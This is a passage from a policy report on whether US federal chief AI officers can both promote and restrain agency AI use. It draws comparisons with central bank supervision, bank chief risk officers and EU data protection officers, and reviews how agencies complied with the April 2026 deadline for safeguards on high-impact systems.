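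### Supporting and restraining the same target

Carrigan's 2018 article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, comes closer to testing a dual mandate. It again compares a broad set of federal agencies and finds that those with more programmes perform worse. It attributes the worse performance largely to conflicting stances, which become more likely as an agency takes on more programmes. This finding is hard to reconcile with his earlier conclusion that mixing programmes is not generally harmful.

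An agency has such a conflict if it pays farmers to grow a crop and also limits the pesticides they use, but not if it pays farmers and regulates airlines. Carrigan's earlier method would have treated the two cases alike. The article also finds that staff in agencies with such conflicts are less certain how their work relates to the agency's priorities, and that this helps explain the poor results. Goal ambiguity is therefore still part of the explanation, but it results from conflicting demands rather than from having many tasks.

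*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* advises reformers to concentrate on agencies whose programmes conflict over the same target, instead of simplifying every agency with several missions. A chief AI officer would be one of the cases to examine, because the officer both encourages and restrains the same programme offices. But the study has the same selection problem as the earlier one, and it concerns whole agencies rather than individual officials.

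### Central banks that supervise banks

Bank supervision can be compared across countries because in some the central bank supervises commercial banks and in others a separate agency does. Setting interest rates is not a promotion duty, but a central bank that sets them to protect weak banks, as the Fed's critics feared in 2010, may allow higher inflation. Central banks are also easier to assess than most regulators because, as Carrigan and Poole point out, inflation is a clear measure of their performance.

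Several early studies found lower inflation in countries where the central bank did not supervise banks. Gabriel, Lazopoulos and Lima, in *Central banks as bank supervisors*, re-examined this using data from 25 industrialised countries between 1960 and 2018. After accounting for global shocks and national policies such as inflation targets, they found that keeping supervision outside the central bank had no significant effect on the level or volatility of inflation. Only eight of the countries changed their arrangements in that period, so there were few chances to compare the same country before and after a change.

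Inflation is a test of monetary policy, but the main question about dual mandates is whether the safety duty suffers. That is harder to study because, as Gabriel and colleagues note, economists have no agreed measure of financial stability. In *The architecture of supervision* (2019), Ampudia, Beck and colleagues used data from many countries and found that joint arrangements were no more closely linked to financial instability than separate ones. They call this evidence only suggestive, and Gabriel and colleagues say the result changes with the statistical method.

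Vasso Ioannidou's 2005 study of the Federal Reserve, which Gabriel and colleagues summarise, found more direct evidence of one duty affecting the other. When the Fed tightened monetary policy, it relaxed its supervision of banks, possibly to compensate them for the strain of higher interest rates. This shows that a joint agency can adjust its safety work to suit its other duty without any visible effect on a national average.

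International comparisons also have a selection problem. In *Who Should Supervise?*, Eichengreen and Dincer studied 140 countries from 1998 to 2010 and found that low-income countries tended to assign supervision to the central bank because it was one of the few public bodies capable of it. In a simple comparison, problems caused by poverty or weak government could therefore look like effects of joint duties.

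Independence from politicians may matter more than separating the duties. Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth, in *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?*, examined reforms in 43 countries between 1999 and 2019. Banks had fewer bad loans after reforms that gave their supervisors more independence, with no loss of efficiency or profit. A central bank can have this independence while holding both duties. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has only a safety duty, but its commissioners have turned out to lack such protection.

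## Bank risk officers and data protection officers

A chief risk officer (CRO) in a bank and a data protection officer (DPO) in a European organisation both work for the employer they have to restrain, as a CAIO does. US and EU rules are meant to keep both officers from holding duties that would give them a stake in the activity they review. Researchers have tested whether risk officers make banks safer, with mixed results. Less evidence supports the EU rule, but it specifies more exactly which duties one person may not combine.

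### What US rules require of a bank's risk officer

The Federal Reserve requires bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer (CRO). This requirement took effect in January 2015. It is part of the Fed's rules for the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law to follow the 2008 financial crisis. According to Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2025* (2025), the CRO must have managed risk at large, complex financial firms, and oversees the limits on how much risk the whole company may take.

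The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) also protects the CRO's independence. The CRO must report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and the company must set the CRO's pay so that it is "consistent with providing an objective assessment" of the company's risks. The rule doesn't list forbidden bonuses, but a bank would struggle to defend a bonus that rose with the profits of the traders whose risks the CRO limits.

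Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, explain why a bank needs someone outside its business lines to oversee risk. A trader can earn large bonuses for years from investments that pay slightly more than others in normal times but lose heavily in a rare bad year. Depositors and other lenders have little reason to stop this, because the government insures depositors and other lenders may expect it to rescue a large bank. They also have difficulty telling skill from hidden risk. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, profit is easier to measure than danger, so a bank that rewards profit will encourage traders to pursue it too hard and take too much risk.

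The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has stricter guidelines for the largest ones. They bar executives who run business lines from overseeing the risk managers, and they require the board or its risk committee to approve the top risk officer's appointment, removal and pay. The OCC (2025) traces the guidelines to a programme it began in 2010 and formalised in 2014. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold for coverage from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion, which would probably reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to 8, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026). The proposal would not change the Federal Reserve's rule.

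### Stronger controls and smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed bank holding companies that together had 78 percent of the assets of the US banking system in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they combined six facts about each bank into an index of the strength of its risk management:

- whether it had a CRO
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives
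- the CRO's pay as a share of the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average.

They then compared the index with each bank's tail risk, meaning its average stock-market loss on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. This loss averaged 4.7 percent a day across all banks and years.

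Banks with stronger controls in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and higher profits in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index had about 11 percent less tail risk in those years. Banks with stronger controls also seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this difference disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted more fully for bank size.

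The pattern also held from 1995 to 2010. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with 5 percent less tail risk in comparisons between banks, and 13 percent less in comparisons of the same bank over time. A 13 percent reduction would lower an average loss of 4.7 percent on a very bad day to about 4.1 percent, which is useful but would not by itself save a bank from a crisis.

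### Cautious banks may choose both

A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also hire a powerful risk officer. The officer would then look effective even if they changed nothing. A bank that plans to take large risks may also hire a powerful risk officer, because it needs strong controls, and a simple comparison would then make risk officers look less useful than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of each by examining how banks reacted to the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Banks that plan their controls around their risks should have strengthened those controls after heavy losses. But the banks with the highest tail risk in 1998 had weaker controls than others in the following years, and did not strengthen them any faster. This suggests that some banks persistently prefer high risk and weak controls, a difference that could make risk officers look more effective than they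 are.

Comparing each bank with itself removes the effect of a fixed culture, but a bank's attitude to risk can also change. A new chief executive, for example, might cut risk and promote the CRO in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore needed something that changed the strength of a bank's controls without affecting its later risk in any other way. They used the average strengthening of controls between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. Banks whose peers had strengthened their controls most tended to have stronger controls themselves, and the part of a bank's control strength predicted by its peers' strengthening was still associated with lower tail risk.

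This test is helpful but not decisive. Banks of similar size may have shared other traits, such as the hope of a government rescue. In the longer comparison, the statistical link between peers' controls and a bank's own was also slightly weaker than economists usually want (an F-statistic of 9.2, against a common threshold of 10). Another method, which used each bank's own history to separate cause from effect, gave the same answer. But the check on its validity produced a perfect score, which often means that a model has too many variables for the check to detect a problem. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain the whole result.

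It is also unclear how much credit the CRO deserves. Ellul and Yerramilli used the CRO's relative pay to measure the officer's power. When they separated this from the quality of the board's oversight, neither was significantly linked to tail risk within the same bank over time. In the crisis years, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with better board oversight, while higher profits were associated with a more powerful CRO. *Risk governance*, a later study of US bank holding companies, found that banks performed better after their boards adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept.

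### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined whether it matters who a bank's chief risk officer (CRO) answers to. The study used 2006 data on 372 US banks and compared the banks' results from July 2007 to December 2008. Having a CRO on the executive board made no significant difference to a bank's stock return.

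The data also include the CRO's reporting line for 85 of the larger banks. For each reporting line listed, the table gives the difference, in percentage points, between banks with that line and the other 72 banks, after adjusting for size, capital, loans and other features. Those 72 banks either had no head of risk or had one who reported to someone else, often the chief financial officer.

| CRO reported directly to | Number of banks | Stock return | Return on equity |
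|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 7 | +24 | +10 |
| The chief executive | 6 | −28 | −17 |

Aebi and colleagues think this is because a chief executive who wants growth may pay too little attention to a subordinate's warnings. The differences are very large, given that the average bank in this group lost 26 percent of its stock-market value, and they rest on 13 banks, so one or two unusual ones could have changed the result. Aebi and colleagues measured reporting lines before the crisis, so the losses cannot have caused them. But they found no equivalent of the peer-bank test and say no valid one exists, so a cautious culture could explain both the reporting line and the smaller losses.

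Their figures on risk committees are a reason not to rely on formal structures alone. Banks with a dedicated committee did worse than banks without one, unless the committee met often. They estimate that a committee had to meet about seven times a year before the benefit of meeting outweighed the penalty associated with having a committee. A committee cannot plausibly harm a bank just by existing, so the penalty probably reflects something else about the banks that set one up and seldom used it.

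Aebi and colleagues recommend putting the CRO and the chief executive on the same level, with both reporting to the board. The Federal Reserve's rule only partly matches this, because the CRO reports directly to the board's committee but also to the chief executive. In the US operations of foreign banks, the US risk officer reports to the US risk committee and the parent bank's global risk officer, not to the local chief executive, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

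### When the law forces a bank to appoint one

Some banks appointed a CRO only when the Dodd-Frank rules required it, which helped researchers separate the effect of having a CRO from the effect of a bank already being cautious. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared these banks with others of similar size that already had one. They measured risk mainly by how much a bank's stock price moved from day to day.

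Risk fell in both groups after the law, but it fell less at the banks that had to appoint a CRO. The difference was equal to 23 percent of the typical bank's risk. Banks that already had a CRO had seen a sharper rise in risk during the crisis, so their risk had further to fall afterwards. This is a more likely explanation for the difference than the requirement making banks riskier. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the difference was no longer significant.

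Only four banks had to appoint a CRO, while 19 already had one, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also wanted to compare banks just above and just below the $50 billion threshold, but there were too few. They had more data on risk committees, which 14 banks had to create or bring up to the legal standard, and found no clear effect there either. The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, finds no evidence that either requirement changed bank risk.

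This finding conflicts less with Ellul and Yerramilli's than it seems to, because the two studies measured different things. Balasubramanyan and colleagues checked whether a bank had a CRO, counting anyone with "risk" in their title. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how senior and well paid the officer was and how attentive the board was. A strong risk officer may help even if simply having one does not. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have filled the post without giving its holder any power.

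### Risk officers who became promoters

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that large US banks with a chief risk officer (CRO) made more use of new and complex derivatives, the kind of contract that later caused heavy losses. The paper suggests two reasons. One is that CROs came to the job aiming for the highest return for a given level of risk. In an American Sociological Association press release, Pernell says that they "rebranded themselves" as people who could help the bank use up its safety margins, which the CROs thought did nothing for shareholders. The other is that managers felt freer to take risks once the bank had someone to watch for them.

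If Pernell and colleagues are right, a safety officer can take on a promotion duty that no rule assigned. A CRO who wants influence has to offer something the business values, and help making money is an obvious choice. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* found a similar variety of roles among banks' risk officers. Some wanted to have a say in major decisions as experts, while others wanted to build risk into how the bank measured performance.

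It is less certain that derivatives trading makes a bank riskier, because banks also use derivatives to reduce risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more derivatives trading had slightly lower tail risk, though the difference was too small to matter. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant change in derivatives trading at the banks that had to appoint a CRO. A bank planning to trade more derivatives might also hire a CRO before doing so.

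### From a bank to a government agency

Leaders of a government agency can face a similar temptation, even though the agency makes no profit and pays no trading bonuses. They get credit for a new AI system soon after launch, while any harm may not be discovered for years, and their successors may have to deal with it. The theory behind independent risk officers depends only on this delay, so it applies to an agency whose leaders want faster adoption.

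The gains measured at banks are harder to generalize to agencies. A bank bears much of the loss from its own recklessness, which gives its directors a reason to listen to the CRO. When an agency's software wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person bears most of the harm. The bank studies also used stock prices to detect risk, and agencies have no comparable daily measure.

The evidence on reporting lines is the hardest to apply to agencies. Giving an official a second boss helps only if that boss wants something different from the first. A bank's chief risk officer who disagrees with the chief executive can go to a committee of directors. An agency head has no board above them, and the White House, which could overrule the agency head, also wants faster adoption.

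### The EU rule on data protection officers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires public authorities and many companies to appoint a data protection officer (DPO). The DPO advises the organisation on its legal duties, monitors whether it meets them, and deals with the government's data protection authority. The DPO cannot order colleagues to stop using data, so the post has less power than a full safety duty requires.

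The GDPR protects the judgement of data protection officers (DPOs). Under Article 38(3), the employer may not tell a DPO how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the DPO for doing it, and the DPO must report directly to the highest level of management. Article 38(6) allows a DPO to have other tasks, but the employer must make sure that they "do not result in a conflict of interests". The GDPR does not define such a conflict.

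The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) did so in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). An employee of a German company chaired its works council, the elected body that represents staff. In 2015 the company and others in its group also made him their DPO. They removed him in December 2017 at the request of the state's data protection authority, and he sued to get the post back. Two German courts agreed with him. The Federal Labour Court then asked the CJEU whether the two roles conflicted.

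Article 38(6) allows a DPO to do other work, but the CJEU held that this work must not impair the DPO's own tasks, because the article aims to keep the DPO independent. One of those tasks is to monitor how the organisation uses personal data. The court concluded that a DPO may not have duties that involve "determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because the DPO would then be reviewing their own decisions. National courts must apply this test case by case, considering how the organisation works and its internal policies.

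The CJEU left the outcome to the German court, which ruled for the company in June 2023. A works council decides which employee data to ask the employer for and how to handle them, so its chair would have been checking choices he had helped make.

### What the test forbids and allows

The test rules out most senior operational posts. The law firm Matheson, in *Two hats, many clashes?*, gives the examples of a chief operating officer and a chief technology officer, and notes that Irish and multinational businesses regularly appoint such people as DPO. The test still allows a DPO to have other duties. A DPO who spends half the week training staff would probably pass, since training doesn't involve deciding why or how the organisation uses data.

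The court's main concern was self-review rather than promotion. The works council chair had a conflict even though he had no duty to encourage the use of data and his other job was to protect employees. By contrast, someone who urges colleagues to adopt a new database but has no part in choosing or designing it does not clearly fail the test. A court could still find a conflict there, because the CJEU also said more broadly that a DPO may not have any task that could impair the role, though it did not say whether encouragement alone would be enough.

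A Belgian case shows that combining two safety jobs can also breach the ban on self-review. In April 2020 the Belgian data protection authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its DPO also headed its compliance, risk management and audit departments. All three departments existed to control the company, not to expand its business. Proximus argued that the DPO only gave advice in those roles. The authority replied that the head of a department decides how that department uses personal data, so nobody independent was checking those three.

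The CJEU also considered a German law that lets an employer remove a DPO only for a serious reason. It ruled that EU countries may give DPOs this extra protection unless it would keep someone with a conflict of interest in the post. Job security is valuable for an official who has to give unwelcome advice, but it would also make an official with divided loyalties harder to replace.

The DPO rule carries over to government more easily than the bank evidence does, since it already applies to public authorities and does not depend on a profit motive. Its ban on instructing the DPO also directly addresses pressure from superiors who want a quick approval. But the judgment interprets a legal text and contains no evidence that organisations with conflicted DPOs protect data any worse. The rule also relies on an outside data protection authority, which the DPO can consult if managers ignore the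 DPO's advice, and which can ban the use of the data. Without such an authority, an independent adviser could tell an agency head that a system was unsafe but could not stop the agency from using it.

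## What chief AI officers are told to do

A chief AI officer (CAIO) can do things that a European data protection officer cannot, such as refuse a waiver or a pilot, but has far less protection. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has defined the job in two memos, and neither prohibits an agency head from telling a CAIO what to decide or replacing one who decides otherwise.

### From the 2023 order to the 2025 memo

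From the start, chief AI officers (CAIOs) had to both promote AI innovation and manage AI's risks. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 gave them primary responsibility for these tasks and for coordinating their agencies' use of AI. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) added 21 specific duties: ten for coordination, four for promotion and seven for managing risk. One of the promotion duties was to advocate for the benefits of AI within the agency and to the public.

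President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order. M-24-10 remained in place until 3 April 2025, when the Office of Management and Budget replaced it with M-25-21, which now governs the post.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
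|---|---|---|
| Encouraging use | The CAIO promotes innovation and advocates for AI | The CAIO promotes "agency-wide responsible AI innovation and adoption" |
| Removing barriers to use | A duty of the CAIO | A duty of the agency, through its AI strategy |
| Compliance with safeguards | The CAIO oversees it | The CAIO oversees it |
| Assessing risks | The CAIO conducts assessments as necessary | The CAIO sets up processes for classifying, reviewing and monitoring systems |
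| Systems that break the rules | The CAIO helps set up controls to keep them out of use | The agency must stop using them; the CAIO has no separate duty |
| Ruling that a system in a listed category doesn't need the safeguards | Only the CAIO | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the CAIO |
| Waivers | Only the CAIO | Only the CAIO |
| Minimum rank at smaller agencies | Grade 15 of the federal pay scale | Grade 14 |

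The White House said it wanted chief AI officers to be "change agents and AI advocates" rather than officers "overseeing layers of bureaucracy". But the Biden administration had already made advocacy one of their duties. The 2025 list of duties omits advocacy, although OMB still asks in its overview for an officer to "champion their agency's AI goals".

The safety duty changed more than the promotion duty. CAIOs are no longer told to assess risks themselves or to help build controls against systems that break the rules. They also lost the exclusive right to exempt a system in a listed category. They now mostly run the process through which others make these decisions. Brookings concluded that the new policy largely reaffirms the old one, which is fair as a description of the promotion duty.

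The White House's fact sheet describes CAIOs as promoting lower-risk AI and mitigating the risks of higher-impact AI, so the two duties would seldom apply to the same system. But in the memo itself, M-25-21, the duty to promote adoption covers the whole agency, including its high-impact systems.

### How an agency approves a high-impact system

Under M-25-21, the CAIO makes some of the safety decisions. Others are left to someone who may want the system even more than the CAIO does. The table shows each step a system goes through. The process does not apply to intelligence agencies or national security systems.

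| Step | Who decides | Does that person also promote AI? | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling that a system in a listed category is not high-impact | An agency official; the CAIO may reverse the ruling | The CAIO does; the official may want the system | The CAIO; OMB on request; the public, in a summary |
| Testing and impact assessment | The agency, which chooses who does the work | Depends on the agency | OMB, in reviews or on request |
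| Independent review | An employee who did not help develop the system | Not necessarily | The official who accepts the risk |
| Accepting the risk | Preferably the official who answers for the programme's results | Usually has a stake in the system | Recorded in the impact assessment |
| Waiving a safeguard | The CAIO, in coordination with other officials | Yes | OMB within 30 days; the public, in a summary |
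| Exempting a pilot | The CAIO | Yes | Recorded centrally in the agency |

The chief AI officer designs the process for deciding which systems are high-impact. When AI is a principal basis for an agency's decision, OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, crime forecasting and decisions on public benefits. A system can still be high-impact if a human makes the final decision. According to Brookings, the 2025 list leaves out election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent, which were both on the earlier list.

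Under M-24-10, the CAIO had to assess the risks before exempting a system in a listed category, and then report the exemption to OMB within 30 days. Now another official can exempt a system by notifying the CAIO in writing, though the CAIO may overrule that official at any time and classify the system as high-impact. The CAIO, who also has a duty to promote AI, is therefore a second check on a colleague who may want to avoid the safeguards. This check works only if the CAIO reads the notices and is willing to overrule the colleague.

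The phrase "principal basis" leaves room for argument, and other agencies can influence how it is interpreted. The list includes pre-employment screening for federal jobs. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI that supports evaluating applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. The advice may be right for a tool that only assists a human evaluator, but it also gives a hiring office an easy reason to skip the safeguards for a tool whose scores evaluators rarely question.

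Before using a high-impact system, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, expected benefits, data and costs, and its likely effects on privacy and civil rights. M-25-21 does not specify who should write the assessment, so the office that wants the system may write it.

An independent reviewer then looks for gaps. The reviewer must work for the agency and must not have been involved in developing the system, but can be someone who chose it from a vendor, argued for buying it, or works for the CAIO. Some agencies have gone further than the memo requires. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the General Services Administration has an AI safety team that examines systems that might be high-impact.

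The reviewer can't block a system. The reviewer's comments go into the assessment and to the official who accepts the risk, and that official may go ahead anyway. Under M-24-10 the review had to meet a stricter standard and establish that the expected benefits outweighed the potential risks. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

An official must sign to accept any remaining risk. OMB wants agencies to give this job to trained people "at the lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to pick someone accountable for what the system is meant to achieve. A good argument for this is that such a person knows the programme and will find it hard to blame anyone else for a failure. But that person can also gain from the system, as a benefits manager with a backlog would from a tool that clears it.

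**Waivers.** Waivers are the clearest case of one person weighing both duties. They can be granted when a requirement would impede critical operations, so the CAIO must weigh the agency's needs against protection for the public. The CAIO cannot delegate the decision and must recertify each waiver every year, but does not need OMB's approval. Agencies can add their own checks. At the General Services Administration, waiver requests go to both the CAIO and a board of senior leaders that the CAIO co-chairs.

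The waiver rules changed less between the two memos than published comparisons suggest. Langevin calls the impediment ground for waivers more permissive than the earlier standard, but M-24-10 worded the grounds the same way. Brookings treats the public disclosure of waivers as new, but M-24-10 also included it.

Under M-24-10, an agency could skip the safeguards only while evaluating a product it might buy or testing a system to meet the rules. M-25-21 also exempts pilots on real cases if they are "of limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still let people opt in or out when possible and apply the safeguards where practicable. OMB set no maximum number of people or months, so the chief AI officer has wide discretion.

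The 24 major agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act must also have an AI governance board. The deputy secretary chairs it and the CAIO is vice-chair. Its members include officials responsible for privacy, civil rights and legal advice, for whom promoting AI is not the main job. But M-25-21 does not require the board to vote on individual systems, and it dropped the earlier rule that the full board meet at least twice a year.

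Once a system is running, the agency must monitor it and stop using it if it no longer meets the minimum practices. The CAIO can push for this by revoking a waiver or reclassifying the system. M-25-21 does not expressly let the CAIO shut down a system that meets every minimum practice but still seems unsafe.

### Who holds the post

Most CAIOs have come from inside government and already had another job there. Wang and colleagues found in a 2024 count that 89 percent of named CAIOs held another post; 29 percent were chief information officers and 15 percent were chief data officers. Only the Justice Department appointed someone from outside government, the computer science professor Jonathan Mayer.

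The roster that GovCIO Media & Research updated on 19 October 2026 shows a similar pattern, with more gaps. GovCIO could not identify a current CAIO at four of the 15 cabinet departments: Energy, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, and Justice. Of the 11 people it named at the others, eight also had a wider data or technology role. Four of the 11 were acting CAIOs. Interior's entry is doubtful because the person named there had changed his job title on LinkedIn in February.

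A post may be filled even when its holder isn't publicly known. M-25-21 requires agencies to tell OMB about a vacancy within 30 days, but it does not require them to tell the public. Still, some agencies have had turnover. Antoine McCord became Homeland Security's CAIO in March 2025 and left in August 2026. At the National Science Foundation, an acting CAIO left after nine months and another acting official reportedly took over. An acting officer who expects to leave within a year has less reason to challenge a system whose harms may take longer than that to appear.

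Denford and colleagues used different measures to compare the backgrounds of Biden's and Trump's members of the Chief AI Officers Council, which coordinates AI policy across agencies. They classified Biden's members by the job they held before joining the council but Trump's members by their current job, which would normally be in government. Their comparison, in which 89 percent of members under Trump had come from a government job against 19 percent under Biden, is therefore unsound. The Stanford figures also make it unlikely that the Biden administration recruited its CAIOs mainly from outside.

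Even the chair of the Chief AI Officers Council has held two posts. The federal chief AI officer chairs the council, according to its *Leadership & Members*, and Gregory Barbaccia held that role while also serving as federal chief information officer. DiMolfetta's *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August* (July 2026) reported his coming departure.

By October 2026 the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services had chief "super intelligence" officers, while most agencies kept the title of chief AI officer. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using the term AI in December. The renaming order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*, so a new title does not change which systems need safeguards.

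### What a second post adds

Chief AI officers (CAIOs) must both promote AI and keep it safe, and those who hold a second post can end up reviewing their own work. Suppose an agency's chief information officer is also its CAIO and has staff who build a tool to sort benefit claims. As CAIO, that official sets up the process for the tool's independent review, may certify the tool as a pilot, and may waive a safeguard that would delay it. M-25-21 says the independent reviewer must not have helped develop the system, but it has no such rule for the person who grants the waiver. The EU's test for data protection officers would probably forbid one person from holding both posts.

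A CAIO with no other post avoids this problem but still has both duties. Paras Malik, the Treasury's chief super intelligence officer, appears to hold only that post, since the roster lists no other for him.

One drawback of banning second posts is that agencies could no longer choose a chief information officer as CAIO. OMB allows this choice partly because that official has "relevant or complementary authorities". A chief information officer can often find out what an agency is building, and delay it, through the ordinary management of its computer systems. A separate CAIO with a small staff could have the same formal powers over AI but hear about systems much later.

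OMB has made it easier to treat the CAIO's work as secondary. M-24-10 required managing AI, rather than data or computing in general, to be "a primary role" of the CAIO at the 24 major agencies. M-25-21 has no such requirement, though it still requires significant expertise in AI.

### The case for a single officer

OMB does not argue directly in either memo for giving both duties to one person. The case for it has to come from OMB's broader reasoning and from what CAIOs have told researchers.

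Speed is the administration's main concern. OMB wants agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks", and the White House promised that accountability for AI would follow the existing process for government computing instead of adding layers of approval. When one officer can both sponsor and clear a system, two officials don't have to negotiate. This saves the most time on waivers and pilots, which the CAIO decides. An ordinary high-impact system already needs an independent reviewer and another official's signature, so dividing the CAIO's duties wouldn't necessarily slow its approval much unless the new safety official could block it.

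Agencies also had practical reasons to appoint CAIOs from within. CAIOs told Wang and colleagues that internal appointees already knew their agency's systems, data and uses of AI, which helped them meet tight deadlines. One added that agencies may resist creating another senior post. Of the 42 agencies that had published plans for complying with M-24-10, 28 identified barriers to responsible AI use, often a lack of funds or trained staff. The Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded".

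A shortage of people who understand AI is a reason to combine the duties only if the CAIO is one of them, and many CAIOs are not specialists. Wang and colleagues could document technology experience outside government for 45 of the 80, and fewer had worked in roles focused on AI. One CAIO thought the council itself knew too little about AI. Most CAIOs do know their agency and its computer systems well. That helps them find systems to promote or check, but it helps less in judging whether a particular model is reliable enough to decide someone's claim. Langevin adds that even a brilliant CAIO is only a first step, because decisions on waivers and reviews need staff who understand both the technology and the agency's work.

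OMB argues that good governance speeds up adoption, and it wants agencies to "redefine AI governance as an enabler of effective and safe innovation". Langevin, who is more critical of the 2025 memo, similarly argues that people who doubt that the government manages AI responsibly are less likely to accept it in areas such as health care. Some of the required work, such as the impact assessment, serves both the promotion and safety duties.

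The argument is weaker where a safeguard takes time and its benefits are hard to see. Suppose testing a fraud detector on rare types of claim would take three months, while the agency loses money to fraud every week. The testing might increase public trust years later, but the CAIO has to answer for the delay now.

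## What has happened under chief AI officers

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. The deadline tested whether chief AI officers (CAIOs), whose job includes promoting AI, would stop the use of systems their colleagues already relied on. Some agencies finished applying the practices, and a few stopped using systems. Others removed the high-impact label from systems, which ended the requirement for them.

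Each agency publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses. In the 2025 inventories, which agencies began posting in January 2026, the entries for more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information about safeguards, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). A blank entry doesn't prove that a safeguard was missing, but the public can't confirm from it that the agency had one.

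### Results of the April deadline

FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table gives results for six of them, from the article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | High-impact systems | What the agency changed | What was still incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 in use | Filled in all nine safeguard entries for each; rolled back or retired four others | Nothing listed |
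| Labor | 1 | Said it had paused or ended any use that fell short | Nothing listed |
| State | 2 | Retired a third, which had been a pilot | An appeal process |
| NASA | 1 | Said it had removed uses that fell short | Monitoring plans and independent review |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 in use | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact | Some of the requirements |
| Energy | None left in use | Relabelled both of the systems it had been using | Not applicable |

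Veterans Affairs has the strongest record because it had to do the most to comply, including for tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. Complying was much easier for Labor, whose one system removes personal details from documents. But these are the agencies' own reports. NASA told FedScoop that its system had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished.

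The Departments of Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice and Transportation neither replied nor posted an update. The silence of Justice and Homeland Security matters most because they use AI in policing and immigration enforcement. High-impact systems made up 36 percent of Justice's inventory and 23 percent of Homeland Security's, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* Homeland Security had been partly shut down for more than 50 days in a budget dispute, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution rejected this as an excuse because officials had known about the deadline for a year.

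### Homeland Security's late update

Homeland Security posted its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. The department had over 50 high-impact systems at various stages and had filled in most of the safeguard entries, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

The department had also retired some contentious tools. Since 2019, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used one called Hurricane Score to rate, from one to five, how likely a person was to evade immigration officers while their case was pending. ICE dropped it, along with a tool for screening job applicants that it had introduced only in January. The deadline may have prompted this, but Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that Hurricane Score hadn't worked as ICE intended. The Transportation Security Administration moved one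 screening tool up to high-impact, the only change in that direction.

Other changes removed information about safeguards. Customs and Border Protection decided without explanation that a tool for checking travellers' identities was not high-impact, and deleted the safeguard entries it had already completed. ICE deleted the safeguard entries for a licence-plate reader that had been in operation since September 2025, and moved the reader back to pilot status, which can exempt a system from the minimum practices. ICE may really have scaled it back, but it gave no reason.

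The inventory is also an unreliable guide to what the department uses. ICE had used a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, but the January inventory listed it as not yet in use. The problem predates the current rules. Lawfare reports that, according to records released in a lawsuit, ICE ran roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. GAO has told the department to check the accuracy of its entries and still lists that recommendation as open. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the department has not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards of transparency.

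### One waiver and 110 exemptions

Waivers have been rare. In April, FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention them and that the Energy Department was one of the few with a waiver in use. Its chief AI officer had waived independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work.

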